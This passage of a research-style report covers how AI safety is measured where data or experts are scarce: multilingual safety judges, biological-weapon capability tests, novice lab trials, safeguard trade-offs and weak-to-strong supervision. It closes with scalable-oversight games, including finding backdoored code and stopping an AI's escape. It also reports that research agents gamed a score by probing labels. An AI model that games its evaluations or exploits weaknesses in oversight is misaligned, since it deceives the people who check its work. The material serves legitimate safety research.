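Other language: 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 14%

The model is twice as likely to give a harmful answer in the second language, but the two test results are identical. Testers who know s and f can recover the true rate from (reported rate − f) / (s − f), which gives 10% for the first language and 20% for the second. But to estimate s, fluent speakers have to read a large sample that includes answers the judge called safe. If 5% of answers are harmful, they must read about 2,000 to find 100 harmful ones.

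Researchers often report the share of answers on which the judge and a person agree, which can hide the problem. In the example, the judge is right about 95% of answers in English and 86% in the other language. A judge that called every answer safe would still be right about 80% in the second language. A better measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

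Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, it is 0.76 in English and 0.51 in the other language.

Published checks give mixed results. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports over 92% agreement between the judge and people on 1,280 answers in ten languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual reviewers. That kappa is between the two values in the example, so the judge could still miss many harmful answers.

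Zhang and colleagues' AI judge agreed with two human evaluators at an average kappa of 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese, and 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese. Kappa was 1.00 in Swahili, but the evaluators read the Swahili answers through Google Translate, and there were only 30 answers per language. In a comparison of three AI judges on 9,450 answers, agreement between the judges was lowest in Javanese, at 0.66, compared with 0.78 in English, though AI judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

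Judges are also inconsistent when they grade the same content in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the most consistent model, GPT-4o, reached a kappa of only 0.54 across languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports values from about 0.2 to 0.55 on six sets of reasoning and comprehension questions, and notes that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Neither paper tested judges on harmful answers, so the results show a general weakness but not how many harmful answers judges miss.

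Few researchers have studied the problem in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers in a major archive of language research that mention AI judges, but only 33 that use them to evaluate work in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge, and researchers tended to trust its verdicts too much.

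Companies also use guard models, which screen requests and answers for harmful content while a system is in use. One recent guard model officially covers 119 languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, but the multilingual training data for such models relies heavily on machine translations from English. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, labelled by native speakers. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or lower on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. General-purpose models did better than guard models, so a model built for safety work is not necessarily the best judge in these languages.

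### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have tried to solve the shortage of fluent reviewers by working together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI. Its members come from nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI (2026). Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes their first joint test, a proof of concept. According to Korea AISI, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B and found multilingual testing feasible but needed to agree on methods.

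*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Both an AI judge and people marked the answers, and the human verdict was final. On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report does not identify which model had which score. In every language, both models stayed within roughly 10% to 15% of their English results.

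The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It disagreed on 5% or less in each of the other four languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili). The amount of training text does not explain this order, since Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili. Different institutes reviewed different languages, usually with only a few people, so differences in how strict the reviewers were may explain some of the variation.

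The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. When a judge misses harmful answers, the model looks safer than it is.

The third test, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Pass rates averaged about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. English had the highest overall pass rate, at around 40%, but the advantage came from only one agent. Each agent attempted every task only once, and a 40% pass rate on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

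The two AI judges disagreed with people more often than in the second test. One disagreed in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which fits the scarce-text explanation better than the second test's results did. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

Low ability also made agents look less safe on these tests, whereas it makes a model look safer when the measure is its rate of harmful answers. Some of the tasks were harmless, and an agent failed them if it could not use the tools properly. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. Because a weak agent can look unsafe on harmless tasks and safe on malicious ones, an overall pass rate does not show how cautious it is.

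### When a model looks safe because it does not understand

A model that does not understand a harmful request may give a confused or irrelevant answer, which does no harm but shows no caution. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) has its judge count incoherent and nonsensical answers as safe, while *Minionese* (2026), a test in 18 languages, excludes incoherent answers. If 20 of 100 answers are harmful, 50 are refusals and 30 are nonsense, the harmful-answer rate is 20% under the first rule and 29% under the second. The *Minionese* filter checks an answer's language, length and characters, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would still count as safe.

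Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured comprehension separately. They gave ten models a tool for fetching a web page and 296 harmful requests in seven languages. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and, if so, whether its final answer was harmful. In the table, the low-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and closed models are those whose developers do not release the parameters.

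| Models | Fetched page, English | Fetched page, low-resource | Harmful after fetching, English | Harmful after fetching, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 33.1% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Four closed models | 39.1% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 60.7% |

The smallest models seem safer in low-resource languages when judged only by their final answers, but they don't refuse more often. Their refusals stayed at about 25%, while the estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in the low-resource languages. When Nawal and colleagues asked these models for an English summary of each request's purpose, they succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the low-resource languages, compared with 60.1% to 94.7% for the larger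 and closed models.

Nawal and colleagues also compared requests that the smallest models had understood with those they had not, excluding requests about copyright. For requests the models understood, harmful answers were about as common in the low-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). For requests they did not understand, the rate was 53.7% in the low-resource languages, compared with 63.8% in English. Failing to understand a request therefore gave only limited protection, perhaps because the models could still read the English web page.

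Azime and colleagues likewise found that models tested in African languages often failed to help with unsafe requests only because the language in their answers was inadequate. The paper calls this "incidental non-assistance". Nawal and colleagues used an AI classifier to sort the answers and had no humans check its labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues found much less incomprehension in Grok, in 2.2% of answers. Correcting for it changed the harmful-answer rates by less than one percentage point, so incomprehension does not explain why Grok was less safe in English. However, Zhang and colleagues used a narrower check. They looked for signs that a model had not understood the language and counted almost any engagement with the content as genuine, whereas Nawal and colleagues also counted generic and unusable answers as failures.

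*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) measures which of several prepared answers a model prefers, so its results don't depend on whether the model can write grammatically. But they also don't show whether the model could produce harmful help of its own.

As models improve, their failure to understand harmful requests offers less protection. In the example at the start of this section, the model understood and could usefully answer 30% of the harmful requests in the second language. If a new version raised that share to 90% and still refused 63% of the requests it could answer, its harmful-answer rate would rise from 10% to 30%. To stay at 10%, it would have to refuse 88%. Rising translation scores show that models are getting better at these languages.

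Better understanding of a language could also help a model recognise and refuse harmful requests, but this may not happen automatically. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that some models' internal activity already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, even when the models fail to refuse. The researchers improved safety by adjusting how that signal leads to a refusal, without retraining the model. Developers may therefore be able to fix part of the problem without collecting much new text.

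The evidence that protection fades comes from comparing different models, which also differ in their safety training. Zhang and colleagues' results for Grok show that a model can understand low-resource languages fairly well and still be safer in them than in English. A more direct test would be to give successive versions of the same model the same requests and record comprehension, refusals and harmful answers separately. If comprehension rose faster than refusals, a good result for an early version would give little reason to trust the next.

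## Safety tests in specialist sciences with few experts and little public data

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI calls its own threshold High.

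When a model scores below a threshold, the result helps justify a company's decision to release it without the safeguards attached to that threshold. Until recently, companies could argue that a model that did worse than experts on written biology questions could not stand in for an expert. METR (2026) points out that this argument no longer works, because models now beat experts on most such tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A test on which a model scores this high can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, though the score does not prove that it is.

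Government institutes also test models, though developers generally set their own thresholds and decide what to release. Most public results concern biology, and Anthropic and OpenAI each group chemistry with it. Much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is classified, so few outsiders could write a realistic nuclear test or mark the answers.

### What a small test can rule out

Specialist tests are often small, because each question takes an expert's time. Suppose a model attempts 40 independent tasks and fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

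p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

A 7% success rate could still matter, since someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of at least one success. Testers would need 149 tasks without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 2%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

Results in the middle of the scale are less precise. If the model succeeds on 20 of the 40 tasks, the usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

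0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40)

or roughly 35% to 65%. If experts score 60% on the same tasks, the test cannot show whether the model is better or worse than they are.

These calculations assume that each task provides separate information. Questions about the same experiment do not, because a model that misunderstands the technique will probably get all of them wrong. For n questions in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the equivalent number of independent questions is

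n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Forty questions in ten groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, provide only as much information as 16 independent questions. A model that succeeded on none of them could still have a true success rate of about 17%, and one that scored 50% could have a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

Even a weak correlation between criteria in the same task noticeably widens the margin of error when each task has many criteria. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, asked them to choose the next step, and marked each choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, more than 400 in all. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%, or about seven points either way. If 420 criteria were independent, the margin would be less than five points.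 The published interval is as wide as one from about 190 independent criteria, and a correlation of only 0.06 within each task is enough to explain the difference.

### Written knowledge and laboratory skill

Written tests measure knowledge that someone has recorded. Laboratory work also depends on skills that people mostly learn by practice, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A test that leaves out those skills tends to overstate the danger.

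AI helps novices a great deal on written and coding tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with ordinary internet access (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But this is an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory problems, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those with only internet access scored 5.1%.

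The benefit was much harder to find in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Both groups could use the internet, including videos. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) turned off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

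Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

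The trial was too small given how few participants finished. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose that, before the trial, someone thought it equally likely that AI doubles the odds or has no effect. If AI doubles the odds, a trial like this one finds no significant benefit 64% of the time. If AI has no effect, that happens about 95% of the time. A finding of no significant benefit should therefore lower their estimate that AI doubles the odds from 50% to only about 40%. The actual result is slightly stronger evidence against doubling, because the AI group did a little worse. A trial with a conventional two-sided test would need about 320 people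 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

A lack of hands-on skill also explains less of the result than it first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' conversations and notebooks for the task of joining pieces of DNA in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested several wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

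Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan (95% interval roughly 25% to 60%). The 29 may have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have done as well with the same plan. Still, bad advice from the models clearly caused part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so the trial may understate how much current models would help.

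### Tests of practical judgement

Other tests give laboratory evidence directly to a model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks for laboratories that handle biological samples. The figures in scientific papers are usually chosen for clarity, so tests based on them may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday work. OpenAI and the enzyme design company Ligo therefore took the tasks from real experiments. An agent must interpret raw images and instrument readings, spot errors, and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

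GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, according to Sina's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report. With 100 independent tasks, the margin of error on Astra's score is at most about nine points, so the gap between the models is too large to be chance. In one task, Astra told two patterns of bands apart but matched them to the wrong samples, and so picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted blank spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% above the reference count. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not mean the model's laboratory judgement is reliable.

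Scarce data could explain these errors, since messy images and failed experiments are rarely published. But the colony miscounts resemble the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues found with coffee mugs, so a general weakness in vision may be enough to explain them. BioBasicsBench tests reading evidence but not handling samples, so even a high score would not show that a model could guide a novice through an experiment.

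Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* comes closer to testing unwritten knowledge. Benchling, which makes laboratory software, collected changes that scientists had made to published procedures to get them to work. It had several experts review the changes, then turned them into tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, GPT-5.6 scored 47.1%, and Kimi K3, an open model, scored 45.7%. The models' errors suggested gaps in practical knowledge.

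In AI Scientists' Last Exam, a test that Sina describes in the same report, researchers let seven models control real equipment in two automated laboratories. The models proposed mixtures, received measurements and tried again, for a total of 4,079 experiments with inexpensive solutions. In the hardest recipe task, none of 54 runs met the target. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.4%, and the upper limit is probably higher because the runs came from only a few models. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at finding recipes in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment, so a safety test in a simulated laboratory could greatly overstate what a model can do in a real one.

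Automated laboratories may also supply the feedback that models lack in these sciences. Sina reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 recipes for producing proteins over six rounds, and cut the cost of production by about 40%. If a model scores low because it lacks feedback, its score could quickly become outdated once developers can buy that feedback.

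### Drawing out the best performance

Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous, because a determined user may get more out of it than the testers did. Refusals are the simplest case. On *LABBench2*, a set of biology research tasks, GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the 14 questions on assembling DNA, which lowered its score. Removing six refused questions would leave only eight, and a score of four out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

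Testers can avoid the problem of refusals by using a version of the model without safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the outside evaluator SecureBio, describes tests on several versions of the model with different safeguards. Its scores leave out refused answers, so they measure what the model can do when it answers, not what the public can get from it.

Like refusals, poor prompting can hide what a model is able to do. Agents in the *LabBench* test interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, yet one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such hints, while a novice might not know which hint to give. How much elicitation testers should use therefore depends on whose use of the model the threshold covers. For CB-1, they need to measure the help that a person with basic training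 could get from the model. For CB-2, they also need to know what the model can do when a skilled team uses it.

The novices in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. More practice might not have helped much, because heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. METR notes that outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, by which time the trial is over.

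### Too few experts

A shortage of experts can bias a test in either direction. If the experts who set the human baseline are rushed or working outside their specialty, the baseline will be too low and a model will beat it too easily, making the model look more dangerous than it is. FutureHouse, which created an earlier set of biology questions called LAB-Bench, warned that its human baseline might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists.

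SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. A slightly weak baseline would not explain a gap of 39 points, and the model scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. But the test uses difficult written questions, and an expert who answers few of them correctly may still be far better than the model at laboratory work.

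Mistakes in a test's answer key usually make a model seem less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, a model that is always right can score only 90%. *LabBench* has a related weakness, because it marks agents against one laboratory's decisions, and another laboratory might reasonably have chosen differently.

Experts may also disagree about open-ended answers, such as a plan for an experiment. Suppose 10% of a model's plans would work, and each of two experts independently approves 80% of the workable plans and 10% of the unworkable ones. The measured success rate is 7% if both experts must approve a plan, and 27% if one approval is enough. With so few experts, the rule for settling disagreements can affect a model's score more than the difference between two models does. AI judges could mark more answers, but the same scarce experts would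 need to check them, just as fluent speakers need to check AI judges in low-resource languages.

OpenAI avoided disagreement in one test, Bio-Probe, by using the results of real experiments as the answers. The test asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, according to OpenAI's description, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The answers come from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, so the model cannot have read them. That is about three results per academic. If results from the same academic had a correlation of 0.5, the 21 results would carry as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones.

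### Secrecy

Test questions have to stay private because some contain information that could help an attacker, and because published questions can end up in training text and inflate later scores. FutureHouse, for example, held back 20% of LAB-Bench to detect this. Secrecy helps keep inflated scores from making a model look more dangerous than it is, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions, weak elicitation or generous marking.

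Those hidden mistakes could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to examine an alarming result more closely than a reassuring one, so uncorrected mistakes are more likely to understate the danger. The GPT-6.2 system card shows how little evidence outsiders may get. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to draw sensitive ideas about biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. It published their overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness" in open-ended thinking about such threats, but withheld their specific findings because these could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but readers have to trust two people's judgement without seeing what it was based on.

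An evaluator with private access can check some of this work without publishing dangerous details. SecureBio chose its own methods and published a technical report. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests in one kind of task, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Those 18 days were enough for written tests but far too few for a laboratory trial. Companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the novice trial.

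### How system cards treat inconclusive results

Companies respond to unclear evidence in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A company can treat a model as High without proof that it has reached that threshold, and a disputed test result then makes little difference to whether users get safeguards.

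Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more definite. It concludes that the model has CB-1 capabilities but is below CB-2, though Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, so an error about CB-2 would not have weakened the existing protection, but it could have delayed any further measures that CB-2 requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the threshold for novel weapons had changed the month before, so readers who compare successive judgements need to check whether the model or the standard changed.

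OpenAI added tests for GPT-6.2 Astra without saying what result would be worrying. In one, the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concern on this test. Exploratory tests help developers learn what to measure, but without a threshold chosen in advance, a developer can interpret almost any score as acceptable. Even a high score would be hard to interpret, given the gap between simulated and real experiments in AI Scientists' Last Exam.

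### Precaution and its cost

When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous without safeguards, H the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards to legitimate users. Safeguards are worth having when

q × H > C

If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost of safeguards, the safeguards are justified at any probability of harm above 0.1%. No test with a few dozen questions could show that the probability is lower than that. This is the main argument for precaution, since a pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people and nobody could undo it. Developers also need months to build reliable classifiers, so METR recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

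CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The report does not show how much the models helped, but it does show that the users of concern include trained people, whom the novice trial did not study.

The same formula can justify almost any restriction if H is large enough and nobody measures C, which is the best argument against relying on precaution alone. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose one biology session in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier wrongly blocks 4% of the rest. It interrupts about 400 legitimate sessions for each malicious one. The people it interrupts may be working on vaccines or diagnostic tests, so the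 interruptions can lead to deaths as well as inconvenience.

Anthropic's experience suggests that many of these interruptions are avoidable. When the company launched Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards, which covered cybersecurity and other subjects as well as biology, would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that has both beneficial and harmful uses. In the example above, the same reduction would leave about 60 interrupted sessions instead of 400. The most important figure for judging the change is how many more malicious requests, if any, the looser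 safeguards miss, but that is much harder to measure.

Vetted access can reduce this burden further. Anthropic releases the same underlying model as Fable, with strong safeguards, and as Mythos, with fewer restrictions for approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes a similar programme that offers its specialist biology model to eligible organisations. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked show that credentials do not guarantee good intentions, so companies still need to monitor approved users. Vetting also disadvantages small laboratories that cannot easily prove who they are.

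Weak evidence justifies more caution when a decision is hard to reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a later trial finds a problem, and METR argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may then be tolerable. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of such a model have to remove the relevant text before training. The open model Kimi K3 scored close to GPT-5.6 on Benchling's tasks, which suggests that restricting closed models will protect the public less as open ones catch up.

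Better trials would make the choice depend less on guesses. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major written benchmark, and METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each. METR gives a 15-point rise in the share of novices who succeed as an example of a result that would clarify the danger. If a large trial of 2026 models again found little benefit, the case for lighter restrictions on novices would be stronger, but companies would still need separate trials with experienced scientists before drawing the same conclusion about CB-2.

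## Experiments on supervising systems that know more than the supervisor

People already supervise AI systems whose work they could not have produced, such as the models that settled long-open problems in mathematics. The supervisor has to spot errors in the work and then use those errors to improve the system. Both steps depend on how much training text the domain has and on whether a program can check the result.

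| Domain | Example | Can the overseer spot an error? | Can the correction improve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich, checkable | A formal proof | Yes, a program checks every step | Yes, the program's verdict can serve as a reward |
| Data-rich, fuzzy | Persuasive expert prose | Often not, without similar expertise | Probably, since the model has read much of what experts know |
| Data-poor, checkable | Code in a rare language | Yes, where the tests cover the error | Only if the model knows enough to act on it |
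| Data-poor, fuzzy | A long-range strategy | Rarely, and perhaps years too late | Very little, since outcomes are few and ambiguous |

Formal proofs are the easiest case to supervise. A computer checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so people only had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem, not read every line. An interpreter for a rare programming language is equally reliable, but a weaker model may be unable to use its output, as Claude Haiku 4.5's results in the esoteric languages showed.

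The hard part of supervising expert prose is noticing errors. A legal opinion can read smoothly and cite real cases but misstate what one of them decided. A specialist might notice, but a client probably would not. Once someone finds the mistake, the model may need little additional training, because its training data includes many correct accounts of similar cases.

Long-range strategy is hard at both steps. Suppose good strategies succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. Someone who starts out thinking a strategy is equally likely to be good or bad should be only 60% confident that it is good after it succeeds. Five independent successes would raise that to 88%, but a company cannot carry out its twenty-year plan five times.

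### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. To find out what the larger model could have achieved, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. The result of the experiment is

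share of the gap recovered = (result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75, and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 90, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or 50%. A share of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor. Scores of 88, 89 and 90 also give 50%, even though the gap is only 2 points, so the share is hard to interpret without the scores.

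On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, models could recover more than 40% when the supervisor and the stronger model were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, models usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the fuzziest of the three and the closest to how developers train chatbots, but three kinds of task are too few to show that fuzziness caused the poor result.

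A strong model can outperform its supervisor if it already knows how to do the task and the labels mainly show it which task to do. It can also learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found signs of both. Larger models copied fewer mistakes. Training that reinforced a model's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the model and its supervisor differed most in size. However, models trained for too long began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

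Burns and colleagues also caution that pretraining text contains many examples of people doing such tasks well, which may make these skills unusually easy to bring out. Data-poor domains offer fewer such examples, so a model may have less skill for weak labels to bring out.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pretraining matters. They took 471 versions of two models with about seven billion parameters each, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each version on labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor. The labels marked which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions failed to outperform their supervisors, while later versions did outperform them, though further pretraining eventually stopped helping.

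Their theory, which describes a much simpler model than a real one, gives a limit on the expected error:

expected error ≤ a × E₀ + (1 − a) × E∞

The weight a starts at 1 and shrinks during training on the weak labels, so the limit moves from a starting value, E₀, towards a floor, E∞. Part of the floor grows with the square of the supervisor's systematic bias. The limit applies only if pretraining has brought the model fairly close to the right answer. From a random start on a hard task, the model fails to learn even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues varied the total amount of pretraining, not the amount on each subject, so the claim that weak supervision will fail in data-poor domains is only an inference.

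Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They tried reinforcement learning with very few examples, with errors in the reward, and with a substitute reward that needed no correct answers. A three-billion-parameter Llama model failed to learn skills that carried over to new problems in any of these settings. It succeeded in all of them after the researchers continued its pretraining on text from the domain and trained it on worked reasoning. The worked reasoning was essential, and the extra text made it more effective. A model that knows too little to use corrections may therefore need more text on the subject before it receives more corrections.

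Better methods may also recover more of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for such methods. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much weaker on code. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

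The 97% may also be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some changed one answer and checked whether the score rose to work out the correct label. Others kept whichever random starting point happened to score best.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

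p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each of the two roles in each game, then compared these with its general rating on a site where users vote on models' answers. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

They also calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. The table gives the estimated success of the best chain when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer.

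| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

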